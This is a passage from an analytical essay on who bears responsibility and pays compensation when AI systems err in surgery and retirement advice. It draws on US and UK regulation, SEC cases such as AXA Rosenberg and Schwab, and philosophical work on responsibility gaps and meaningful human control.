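A tool that revises the member's plan every month would probably meet the second condition, but one the member consults only once, on the day they retire, might not. The first condition could also be a problem, because a recommendation to hold 80% in shares is clearly investment advice, but a recommendation to withdraw 15,000 a year may not be.

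The Department of Labor tried to replace this test in 2024 with a rule that would have made more advisers fiduciaries. Two federal courts in Texas suspended the rule before it took effect, and both struck it down in March 2026. The Department then restored the 1975 test to the published regulations in its *Retirement Security Rule* (2026). It says there that it has no current plans for another rule, and Groom Law Group, in *DOL rolls back 2024 fiduciary rule* (2026), doesn't expect one under the present administration.

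The change matters most for one-off advice to move savings from a workplace plan to an individual retirement account, often the largest financial decision a retiree makes. In 2020, the department argued that a first such recommendation could count as regular advice if the adviser expected to keep advising the saver. Courts rejected that reading, and the department has now withdrawn it. Groom Law Group notes that the status of an older letter, which said such recommendations were generally not investment advice, still needs clarification.

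Daniel Aronowitz, who heads the department's benefits agency, argues that the 2024 rule wrongly covered brokers and insurance agents who had no relationship of trust with the saver, and that the SEC and the states already regulate them. His point about existing regulation is fair for registered robo-advisers, which owe a fiduciary duty under the Advisers Act anyway. It is less convincing when an insurance company's software recommends the company's own annuity, because insurance sales standards are generally weaker than a fiduciary duty.

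In the UK, how a member seeks compensation depends on the type of plan. If trustees run it, they owe the member a fiduciary duty, and the member can complain to the Pensions Ombudsman, who can order the trustees to make up financial losses, with no upper limit. If a pension company runs it under a contract with each member, the company must follow the Consumer Duty, and complaints about its advice go to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

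### The chatbot user

A chatbot company isn't normally registered as an investment adviser and doesn't accept a fiduciary duty. Whether US law might sometimes impose one is largely untested. The Advisers Act covers businesses that give advice about securities for pay, but it exempts publishers of general, impersonal advice. A subscription chatbot that designs a portfolio around one retiree's circumstances doesn't fit that exemption well.

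If the company has no fiduciary duty to the retiree, the retiree could claim that it was negligent or that its product was defective. But under either theory, US courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses, unlike a surgical patient's physical injuries. The company's terms probably also tell users not to rely on the chatbot for financial advice, and limit what the company will pay if they do.

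In the UK, the retiree can't use the ombudsman or the compensation scheme if the chatbot falls outside the regulatory perimeter. Consumer protection law may help, but its effectiveness can depend on the context, according to a Law Commission paper cited by Mills. The law firm Freshfields reports in *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) that 67% of consumers in research for the Mills review were highly concerned about a lack of protection if AI in financial services went wrong.

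The regulatory perimeter depends on what a company does, not on the technology it uses. A regulated firm needs permission to make a personal recommendation about investments. Without giving full advice, it can offer "targeted support", recommendations designed for a group of people with similar characteristics. It might suggest a 4% withdrawal rate to retirees in their sixties with no other savings. A chatbot can ask about a retiree's health, rent and grandchildren and suggest a rate for that person alone, so the more personal recommendation may come with less protection.

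Mills reports that regulated firms find this unfair, and he worries that the boundary could blur further if chatbot companies earn referral fees from the pension providers they recommend, or sell them a better position in their answers. He hasn't seen technology companies try to make financial services a core business, but people already use their products for financial help. *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo* (Woods, 2026) cites a TD Bank survey in which the share of Americans using AI to help manage their personal finances rose from 10% to 55% in a year.

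Responsibility becomes even harder to assign if an AI agent carries out the plan. A retiree's own agent might misread an instruction and tell a regulated pension provider to sell everything. The provider would have carried out a valid order, the agent's developer may have disclaimed liability, and a third company may have supplied the model. Freshfields notes that firms that can't settle who pays for such losses are likely to demand that a person confirm every step, which would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

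### How much did the bad plan cost?

Compensation usually aims to put the retiree where suitable advice would have left them. With 80% in shares, each retiree lost 60,000 when shares fell 25%. With 40% in shares, each would still have lost 30,000. The bad plan therefore caused half of the loss, if we ignore withdrawals and assume that bonds held steady.

The firm could easily dispute this figure. If it persuaded the ombudsman that 60% in shares would also have been suitable, the loss from the bad plan would drop to 15,000. It could also argue that the retiree would have ignored cautious advice. When the Financial Ombudsman Service can't tell what a customer would have done, it often uses the return on a published index as a benchmark. In ERISA cases, courts compare the account's return with what a prudent investment would have earned, but federal appeals courts have disagreed over who must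 prove that the breach caused the loss.

Compensation also depends on the date when the loss is calculated. If shares recovered completely before the ombudsman decided, a retiree who had kept their shares might have almost no loss to claim. One who had panicked and sold at the bottom would still have a large loss, which the firm might blame on the panic. The retiree could reply that they had warned the firm they couldn't cope with a large loss. If shares had risen instead of falling, the same bad plan would have made money, and there would be no loss to compensate.

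Excessive withdrawals can cause serious harm but little measurable loss. With the same 2% real growth as in the earlier example and no market fall, the account is about £15,600 smaller after five years than it would have been with the lower withdrawals, but the retiree has also received an extra £15,000, so the measurable loss is only about £600. The real harm is that the money runs out at about 93 instead of 102 if the higher withdrawals continue, and nobody knows whether the retiree will live that long. If someone discovers the mistake after five years and the retiree goes back to £12,000 a year, the savings last until just before 100. Correcting the plan early is therefore worth far more to this retiree than the compensation would be.

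People who discover an error late may also have no claim. ERISA generally bars a claim six years after the breach, or three years after the member actually learned of it if that comes first, though fraud or concealment can extend the limit. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service normally allows six years from the event or, if later, three years from when the customer knew or should have known there was cause to complain. In 2025 the Treasury proposed adding an absolute limit of ten years, which could exclude some pension errors that take longer than that to come to light.

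### What the SEC has punished

The closest precedents are four settlements between the SEC and firms that invested by algorithm. The first followed a programming mistake at AXA Rosenberg, which managed money for institutions using a model that made decisions with little human involvement. One part of the model estimated the risks of each investment, and another, the optimiser, weighed those risks against expected returns to build a portfolio.

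According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), two programmers connected a new version of the risk program to the optimiser in April 2007. Some risks reached the optimiser as percentages and others as decimals. The optimiser was supposed to convert the decimals but didn't, so a risk of 5% could be read as 0.05%, a hundredth of its true size. The optimiser therefore gave too little weight to risks that many companies share, such as exposure to one industry. Nobody independent had checked the programmers' work, and simulations before the launch did not reveal the fault.

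An employee found the error in June 2009 and wanted to fix it at once. The SEC (2011) found that the firm's co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, told staff to keep quiet and not to fix it immediately. Clients had already complained about poor returns and too much exposure to certain industries. The firm blamed market volatility, which must have sounded believable so soon after the 2008 crash. It corrected the model that autumn but didn't tell clients until April 2010, after the SEC had announced an inspection. The error had harmed 608 of the firm's 1,421 portfolios.

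A client in that position sees only a disappointing return. The firm can rerun the model without the fault to separate the fault's effect from the market's. The firm therefore has the best evidence about whether the market was responsible, but also the most reason to blame it.

Automated advice can lower clients' returns even without a software bug. From 2015 to 2018, Schwab's robo-adviser held between 6% and 29.4% of clients' money in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) describes internal analyses showing that the cash would lower clients' returns under most market conditions. Schwab advertised the service as having no advisory fee, but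 its bank lent the cash out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. If a client with $100,000 held 20% of it in cash earning 1% instead of 5% elsewhere, they would earn $800 less a year.

Betterment's case concerned tax-loss harvesting, selling investments that have fallen in value so that the loss reduces the client's tax bill. The strategy is useful only for savings held outside tax-sheltered retirement accounts. Betterment had told clients that it scanned their accounts every day, but then switched to every other day, according to Seward & Kissel (2023). Its software also had two coding errors. One turned the service off for at least 150 accounts whose owners had turned it on, FA Magazine (2023) reports.

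InvestmentNews' *Betterment pays $9 million to settle SEC charges over tax-loss harvesting* (2023) puts the lost tax benefits at about $4 million across more than 25,000 accounts. That averages roughly $160 per account, too little for almost anyone to hire a lawyer. In 2018, the SEC brought a similar case against another robo-adviser, Wealthfront, which paid $250,000 after falsely telling clients that it monitored their accounts for trades that could cancel the tax benefit.

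Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager, knew about weaknesses in its investment models for years without properly fixing them. An employee changed more than a dozen models without permission, so the firm made investments it wouldn't otherwise have made. InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M* quotes the firm as saying that it self-reported the problem in 2023 and promptly compensated the clients who had lost money.

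| Case | What the SEC objected to | Money for clients | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg, 2011 | Concealing the error, misleading clients and weak controls | $217 million | $25 million from the firm and $2.5 million from Rosenberg, whom the SEC also barred from the industry for life |
| Schwab, 2022 | Misleading clients about the cash | $187 million, including the penalty | $135 million |
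| Betterment, 2023 | Misleading clients about the tax service, and failures over notices and records | The firm agreed to distribute funds to them | $9 million |
| Two Sigma, 2025 | Failing to address known weaknesses, poor supervision and a separate breach of whistleblower rules | $165 million | $90 million |

The SEC (2023) announced Betterment's settlement, and Newsfile's *SEC Charges Two Sigma for Failing to Address Known Vulnerabilities* (2025) includes the SEC's summary of Two Sigma's settlement.

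The SEC did not punish any firm in the four settlements simply because its algorithm made a mistake. It punished AXA Rosenberg mainly for hiding the mistake, although it also objected to controls that had been inadequate since 2007, two years before anyone knew about the error. Schwab's software did what the company wanted, and the violation was in the explanation the company gave clients. The Two Sigma case came closest to a penalty for a bad model, but the firm had known about the weaknesses and left them in place.

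This approach gives firms a good reason to report their errors. The SEC (2012) took no action against an AXA Rosenberg executive who had wanted to inform the chief executive and later cooperated with investigators. But under this approach, a robo-adviser that tested its withdrawal software carefully, found a fault late and disclosed it immediately might face no penalty, and its clients would have to pursue compensation themselves.

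The precedents have other limits. The firms settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's reasoning. All four cases involved registered advisers, and none concerned how much a retiree should withdraw. Only the AXA Rosenberg settlements penalised a senior individual.

### Where the UK's rules come under strain

UK rules make it easier to identify a responsible individual, at least while people remain closely involved. Mills assesses five sets of rules against the five human roles, from operator to observer.

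| Rules | Operator | Collaborator | Consultant | Approver | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Effective | Effective | Effective | More complex | Pressure point |
| Consumer Duty | Effective | Effective | Effective | More complex | Pressure point |
| Boundary between advice and guidance | Effective | Effective | More complex | Pressure point | Firms may exploit the gap |
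| Regulatory perimeter | Effective | More complex | Emerging pressure point | Pressure point | Possible mismatch |
| Operational resilience | More complex | More complex | More complex | Pressure point | Possible system-wide failure |

Suppose a manager at a pension company is responsible for its withdrawal software under the Senior Managers Regime. If employees discuss each plan with the software, the manager can cite the employees' records and the plans they rejected as evidence of reasonable steps. If the software changes withdrawals every month and employees only watch a dashboard, the manager is still responsible but may struggle to prove that anyone had meaningful control. Firms have asked what counts as reasonable steps in that case, and Freshfields reports that a parliamentary committee urged the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026.

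Mills also values the regime because a company racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of doing business, whereas a manager whose own career is at risk would find penalties harder to dismiss. But penalising the manager doesn't compensate the retiree, who still needs the firm, the ombudsman or the compensation scheme to pay.

Consent is the main difficulty with the Consumer Duty. A retiree might approve the software's limits once and then never look at the many small decisions it makes within them. The firm would then struggle to show that the retiree understood what they had agreed to.

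The regulatory perimeter comes under strain earlier, when the AI is only a collaborator. A chatbot can influence a retiree's choice by mentioning some options first, without touching the account. If it recommends a specific plan, it may be giving something very like regulated advice from outside the perimeter. Protection could therefore fail for the chatbot user while the software is still fairly simple, even though the Senior Managers Regime would still work well inside a pension company using the same model.

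Operational resilience rules require firms to keep important services running through disruptions. Even a simple AI tool can make this harder if many firms depend on the same supplier. A shared fault could also strain the compensation scheme. If it bankrupted several advice firms at once, the surviving firms would have to fund the compensation, perhaps while dealing with the same fault.

### Can software owe a duty if it can't be punished?

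Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, thinks AI can't yet be a trustworthy financial adviser because it doesn't face the consequences a human adviser does. A human who betrays a client may face penalties, a lawsuit or prison, but Vereckey reports Lo's point that chatbots "will not go to prison" for bad advice. Without the threat of such consequences, Lo says, the duty to act in the client's best interest "has no teeth".

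The company behind the software can suffer consequences that the software can't. The people who built, tested and sold AXA Rosenberg's model could fear a penalty, and only they could fix the model. Human advice works similarly, since an adviser's firm or insurer usually pays when a client wins a claim. The threat of punishment didn't stop Rosenberg from hiding the error, but it did help clients get their money back.

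This reply works well for the robo-adviser's client, because the law already places the duty on a firm. It works less well for the member of an employer's plan, because the committee may have acted prudently and the supplier may not have been a fiduciary. For the chatbot user it mostly fails at present. The chatbot company has money and employees who could fix the fault, but the law may not require it to act in the retiree's interest. Lo is right that the duty has no force there, though this is due more to a gap in the law than to the nature of software.

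Lo's solution is to build a model that always puts the client's interests first. He plans to train it on US laws, regulations and court cases about financial ethics, which he calls "a fossil record" of the ways people have tried to exploit investors. It might well avoid recommending an investment just because someone earns a commission on it. But it could still get a withdrawal rate wrong, and Lo plans to release it free to the public. Unless some organisation agreed to take responsibility for its advice, a retiree who followed a bad plan would have no better claim than the chatbot user has now.

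## Is anyone to blame when nobody could have foreseen the error?

A court can sometimes order a company to compensate an injured person even if nobody at the company did anything wrong, but it seems unfair to blame people for something they could neither predict nor prevent. Suppose the gallbladder robot badly injures a patient whose bile ducts have a very rare arrangement by cutting the main duct. Everyone involved has a good excuse, because the manufacturer had tested the software on thousands of varied images, the hospital had trained the surgeon well, and the surgeon had checked the anatomy carefully before approving the cut.

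Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would make such cases common. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to autonomous weapons and explained why the machine can't take the blame either. Their combined argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have known the relevant facts.
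2. The maker of a learning machine can't fully predict or control what it will do.
3. The user can't either.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
5. Therefore, some harms have nobody whom it would be fair to blame.

Matthias thought society had to either accept this gap in responsibility or give up learning machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because respect for enemies requires that someone can answer for their deaths. This conclusion doesn't apply as easily to surgery, because the patient agrees to the operation and hopes to benefit from it.

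### Do the premises hold?

Most people agree that blame requires some control and foresight, but they can disagree about how much foresight. A manufacturer may know that its software mislabels 3 ducts in every 1,000 without knowing which patients will be affected. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they are "not a guarantee against errors of the machine". That seems too strict, since people blame a speeding driver for taking an unreasonable risk even though the driver doesn't know which pedestrian they might hit.

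The claim that makers lose control is most convincing for machines that keep learning while in use. Matthias describes lifts that learn by trial and error how to respond to the traffic in an office building, and imagines one stranding an executive on the 34th floor. Errors are unavoidable in this kind of learning because the machine has to try things that may not work.

The gallbladder robot in *SRT-H* learned from recordings before its test, so engineers could test the same program on any number of images. But they can't inspect a neural network to find everything it has failed to learn. If none of their images include a rare arrangement of ducts, they may discover the weakness only when a patient is injured. Mills expects some financial models to keep learning after launch, which would make them harder to test and audit.

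Many errors in retirement finance can be traced to people, so the argument that nobody could have foreseen them doesn't apply. If software lets every retiree withdraw 5% a year, a person chose that rule. Programmers introduced the fault in AXA Rosenberg's model, and the firm's co-founder hid it. A chatbot's bad advice comes closer to an unforeseeable error, but the company behind it knows that such models sometimes give plausible wrong answers.

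The claim about users holds for a surgeon watching a three-second cut, but much less for one who can study the duct before approving the cut. A retiree has time to object to a withdrawal plan but may not recognise a bad one.

Matthias's medical example is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its programmers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this also meant more false alarms. Matthias says that they did their best and that a human can't check the results, since the program is meant for places without an experienced pathologist. But somebody decided that the false alarms were acceptable, and somebody sent the program to clinics knowing it would produce them. They may have been right, but they could hardly say that the false alarms were unforeseeable.

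The argument therefore works for a fairly narrow set of harms, those of a kind that reasonable tests would not have revealed.

### Four gaps, and what compensation can close

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that blame is only part of the problem. They distinguish four gaps, and the table shows how these apply to surgery and pensions.

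| Gap | What is missing | Surgical example | Pension example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care, but the robot cut the wrong duct | A model that learns in use drifts towards unsuitable plans that no reasonable test predicted |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to the people it affects | The surgeon can't tell the patient why the software chose that duct | An adviser can't tell a retiree why their income fell |
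| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to the public | A public hospital can't explain its robot because the supplier keeps the details secret | A public pension fund can't explain a model that it bought |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | Engineers assume that patient safety is the hospital's job | Staff know about a fault but keep quiet |

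Compensation can close none, some or all of these gaps, depending on what comes with the money. Suppose the patient with the injured bile duct receives £200,000. If a no-fault fund pays it and nobody investigates, all four gaps may remain. If the same sum follows a trial in which an engineer explains the error and the judge finds that a manager ignored warnings, the patient has both an explanation and someone to blame. To close the other two gaps, the public hospital would have to explain publicly why it bought the robot, and the manufacturer would have to change how its staff look for and respond to faults.

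If everyone took reasonable care, a trial can't find anyone at fault, although the engineer can still explain what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that liability normally requires provable harm, so a company that takes a reckless risk but happens to cause no harm usually isn't liable.

They don't think more transparent algorithms would be enough either. A few experts might be able to explain an error months later even though nobody could have predicted it. But a manager who puts an opaque machine into use, knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour, may deserve blame for that decision even if nobody ever explains the error.

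### Can someone answer for it anyway?

That manager illustrates the most common reply to Matthias, that people are responsible for choosing to use a machine when they can foresee the kinds of errors it might make. Sparrow compares this with artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts that a shell may land in the wrong place. He thinks it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible once weapons really choose their own targets.

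It suits a surgical robot better, because the robot has few tasks and most of its possible errors are easy to list. Suppose a hospital knows that its robot injures the main bile duct in 5 of every 1,000 operations, and its surgeons injure it in 3. The hospital can't claim to be surprised by the injuries, and it needs a very good reason for using the robot. If the robot's rate were 1 in 1,000, the hospital would still have to answer for its choice but would deserve little or no blame for the injury.

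Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that nobody will be to blame for some harms. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this. They think society can also tolerate AI failures, provided the technology reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as low as possible and fails as rarely as technically feasible.

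A robot could meet the condition on total risk and still fail the one on individual risk. The robot in the earlier example always misreads the ducts of one patient in 500. If it injures nobody else, its overall injury rate is 0.2%, which is better than the surgeons' 0.3%, but a patient with that anatomy is certain to be injured. Using the robot seems reasonable while nobody knows about this weakness. Once the manufacturer discovers it and a scan could identify those patients, operating on them with the robot is no longer reasonable.

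Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Simpson and Müller assume an answer to the hardest question, which is what counts as reasonable care with AI. Engineers have long experience with bridges but much less with learning machines. If engineers alone set the standard, they may in good faith excuse failures that the public would not. Courts have faced this problem in medicine and have moved away from relying entirely on doctors' opinions about what other doctors should have done.

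Someone could also accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* proposes a "blank check", under which a person of high standing agrees to answer for whatever an autonomous machine does, even if they didn't cause it. The UK's Senior Managers Regime is a weaker version, since the manager only has to take reasonable steps. Such an agreement gives the injured person someone to question, and gives the person who signs it a strong reason to insist on good tests. But it can't make the signer guilty of an error they couldn't have foreseen, and a company that treats them as guilty anyway is using them as a scapegoat.

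Sceptics also say that large organisations already have this problem. If a nurse, a technician, a surgeon and a purchasing committee each make a small mistake, the patient may suffer a serious injury for which nobody deserves much blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that it is older than AI, but think AI makes it worse by adding more companies and an opaque model.

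An AI error may be easier to reconstruct than a human one if the images and the exact version of the software have been kept, whereas a surgeon may not remember or admit why they cut.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

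One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on them. But the pilots had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, because the autopilot normally did it. A surgeon who takes over from a robot halfway through a difficult operation could be in a similar position.

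In 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona after what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe as a technical failure in its sensing system. Prosecutors charged the operator in the driver's seat but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, since investigators found she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had given her the tedious job of watching a machine that usually drove itself, and people are known to be bad at that.

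Elish's worry and Matthias's can both apply to the same accident. An engineer may escape blame because nobody could have predicted the error, while the surgeon is blamed for not stopping it within two seconds. At a pension company, the person blamed might be a junior employee who approves hundreds of withdrawal plans a day. When a firm says a human is responsible for its software, it is worth asking whether that person could have prevented the error.

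### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned it into a theory with two conditions, tracking and tracing, which apply to the machine together with the people and organisations around it.

Tracking requires the whole system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. Schwab's cash-heavy portfolios failed this condition because they did not sufficiently track clients' reasons, even though Schwab fully controlled the software.

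Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can and can't do, recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for it, and can fulfil that role. A surgeon who can't press the stop button in time may not qualify. A senior engineer who knows the robot's weaknesses and has the authority to delay its launch might meet the condition better than the surgeon.

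Meaningful control therefore doesn't always require a human to approve each action. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that a self-driving car could satisfy the conditions without supervision in a dedicated lane with clear signs, because such a lane contains little that is hard for the car to interpret. A robot that mills bone to a reviewed plan is in a similar position, but this isn't true of a robot that cuts through inflamed tissue around a gallbladder or a program that rewrites its own rules in unpredictable ways.

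The theory is more useful for identifying bad arrangements than for certifying good ones. It requires "sufficient" knowledge without specifying how much. The relevant people may also want different things. A retiree may want a high income now while the retiree's children want the savings to last, so someone still has to decide whose reasons the software should follow.

### What does consent transfer?

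A patient's consent makes the operation lawful and means the patient accepts the risk of some harm even if everyone does their job well. It does not excuse carelessness. In the UK, a hospital can't use a consent form to escape liability for injuries its negligence causes.

Consent also covers only what the patient understands. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), UK doctors have had to take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. Someone who agrees to "robotic surgery" probably imagines a surgeon at the controls. If software will choose which duct to cut, many patients would want to know, and a court might well agree that they should have been told. The surgeon can also warn that new software may fail in ways nobody has yet seen, but agreeing to an unknown risk is much weaker consent than accepting a 3-in-1,000 risk of a particular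 injury.

A retiree who lets an AI agent manage their savings approves years of decisions in advance. If the agent makes ten small decisions every working day, it will make about 2,500 a year and more than 60,000 over a 25-year retirement. Mills warns that one-off consent may not be enough to cover so many decisions.

Small decisions can also add up to something the retiree never agreed to. Suppose a retiree with 40% of their money in shares allows the agent to change that percentage by up to one point a month. If the agent raises it by a point every month, it reaches 80% in three years and four months, even though every change was within the limit. A limit on the total change would prevent this, as would a permission that expires each year.

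Mills says consumers need a way to give agents limited, revocable permission that firms can check immediately. The UK has no standard way to do this across financial services. Its current system for sharing bank data relies on a person clicking "approve", which doesn't suit an agent that may act weeks later.

Retirees can withdraw an AI agent's permission to manage their money, whereas a surgical patient under anaesthetic can't change their mind. But the retiree has to notice a problem first, and may be less able to do so at 85 than at 67. Under English law, an ordinary power of attorney ends when the person who gave it loses mental capacity, while a registered lasting power can continue. Designers of AI agents' permissions will have to decide what happens to those permissions when the user loses capacity.

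In the survey for the Mills review, 36% of UK adults said they would probably or definitely use AI that reviews their finances and makes recommendations, and 30% said the same of AI that acts but asks permission each time, compared with the one in five who would let it act by itself. Only about two in five knew what protection they would have when using general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, and people can't meaningfully agree to give up protections they don't know about. One focus-group member wondered whether a customer who lost money would be protected or would turn out to have "signed this secret waiver".

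### The right to challenge an automated decision

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

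The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows significant automated decisions in more circumstances, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive information such as health data. Firms must still tell people about these decisions and let them ask for human intervention. The United States has no equivalent general federal right.

These rights could help a retiree whose income the software reduces automatically. They probably wouldn't apply if a chatbot recommended the reduction and the retiree made it. They are also of little use to the patient, because nobody can reverse the incision, and the surgeon's approval probably means that the software didn't decide alone.

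European regulators say that a firm can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee give token approval to every decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court went further and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a withdrawal plan might count as one if employees almost always accept the software's plans.

Mills says consumers can contest a decision only if they recognise that something has gone wrong and know where to complain. The firm also needs records of what happened and enough understanding of the software to explain it. When a pension error develops slowly, recognising it is likely to be the hardest part.

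### Could the AI itself be responsible?

If no human deserves the blame, one alternative is to hold the AI responsible. The best argument for this is legal rather than moral. Companies are legal persons that can own property, sign contracts and lose lawsuits, even though they have no feelings. If a surgical robot had a similar status and its own insurance, an injured patient could sue the robot without working out which engineer, supplier or surgeon made the mistake. That might also spare the surgeon from becoming a scapegoat. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider "electronic personhood" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, but the Commission never proposed it.

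The money would still have to come from people or companies. If a manufacturer gave each robot £100,000 and the law freed the manufacturer from further liability, a patient with a £1 million injury would be left £900,000 short. Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund could pay the patient without making the robot a person. The comparison with companies also has a weakness, because a company has directors whom a court can punish or disqualify.

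Moral responsibility is even harder to assign. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this difficulty the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow argues that punishment must make offenders suffer in such a way that others would feel they had wronged them if they turned out to be innocent. Switching off today's retirement withdrawal software might satisfy an angry retiree, but there is no good reason to think the software would suffer in that way.

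Sparrow allows that a future machine might meet this standard, although he doubts it. People would then owe the machine moral concern, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots to war in place of soldiers. He compares autonomous weapons that don't meet the standard to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but can't bear full responsibility. Some people disagree that punishment requires suffering, since it can also deter or express condemnation. But, as with AXA Rosenberg's model, the people who need deterring are those who build and test the software.

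In an address to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. His warning about responsibility applies whether or not machines can suffer, because a manufacturer that could blame its robot would have less reason to look for its own mistakes.

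The objection is strong against any form of personhood that lets the manufacturer escape liability, and weaker against one that only adds an insured defendant. It also doesn't settle whether the surgeon, the hospital or the manufacturer should answer for the injured bile duct. *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Pope Leo considers it most urgent to identify international institutions that can put ethical principles for AI into practice.

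## Who should validate machine decisions?

Finding a machine's error before it causes harm, or at least early, is a separate job from providing compensation, explanation and blame afterward. The main candidates for this job are the professional who uses the machine, the company that makes or sells it, the hospital or pension plan that deploys it, an independent certifier, a public regulator and a second AI system.

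The table applies the same five tests to each validator. A validator is independent if it gains nothing by approving the system, and it has access if it can examine the model, its data and its logs as well as its outputs. The last column shows what validators lose if they approve a bad system, since people check more carefully when they have something to lose.

| Candidate | Independence | Access | Competence | Watching after release | Cost of being wrong |
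|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | Fair | Outputs only | Knows the patient or client, rarely the model | One case at a time | High: a lawsuit or a lost licence |
| Maker or firm | Low | Full | High | Good, if customers send back data | High if injured people can claim, otherwise low |
| Hospital or pension plan | Fair before purchase, weaker after | Local results, rarely the model | Varies with size and wealth | Good for its own patients or members | Moderate |
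| Independent certifier | Depends on who pays | Whatever the contract allows | Potentially high | Only if someone pays for it | Mostly reputation |
| Public regulator | High | Can demand it | Mixed | Good across many firms, if they report | Criticism, rarely money |
| Second AI system | Low if it shares the first one's training data | Every output | Unknown until tested | Continuous | None |

### The professional and the maker

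A surgeon may know that a patient had an earlier operation and that the scan looks odd, and she could lose a lawsuit if she ignores either. Few others have as much at stake in the individual case. But people who review a machine's output often accept its errors, and even an alert surgeon sees too few operations to judge the machine's overall error rate. If a robot injured the main bile duct in 6 of every 1,000 operations, twice the usual rate for surgeons, a surgeon who supervised 100 operations a year would have a 55% chance of seeing no such injury in that time.

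A financial agent may act too often for anyone to check each step. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a speaker who called it unrealistic to rely on a human for every agent action. Professionals can still decide whether the machine suits a particular patient or client and report what goes wrong, but somebody else has to establish how reliable the machine is.

The maker has the model, the training data and the engineers who understand them. Under strict liability, the maker would be liable even if it had taken reasonable care, so it would want to find faults that outsiders might never think to look for. Its insurer would want the same, and would see claims from many hospitals, which can reveal preventable injuries. In 1989, Tinker and colleagues reviewed 1,175 closed malpractice claims over anaesthesia in the United States and judged that additional monitors could have prevented nearly a third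 of the injuries.

However, liability motivates a company only to the extent that it expects the people harmed to claim. Suppose a test costs £1 million and would prevent £3 million of harm. If 90% of the harm would lead to successful claims, the test saves the company £2.7 million in compensation and is worth running. If only 10% would, it saves £300,000 and the company has a financial reason to skip it. Injured bile ducts are probably closer to the first case, and slightly excessive pension withdrawals to the second.

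In 1998, the economists Polinsky and Shavell suggested correcting damages by dividing the harm by the probability that the company will have to pay for it. If that probability is 10%, each successful claimant receives ten times their loss. This could work for scattered injuries but suits pension software badly, because the same fault affects every account. Once one retiree proves the fault, all the others may claim too, and owing ten times everyone's loss could bankrupt the firm before it pays most of them.

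### Hospitals and pension plans

Hospitals can test a model on the patients it will affect. The best-known case in which such testing overturned a vendor's claims involved a model that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn staff about patients who might develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic, the electronic health records company that sold the model, had reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on a standard measure: the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

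In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Epic disputed the analysis, but in 2022 it released a revised model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

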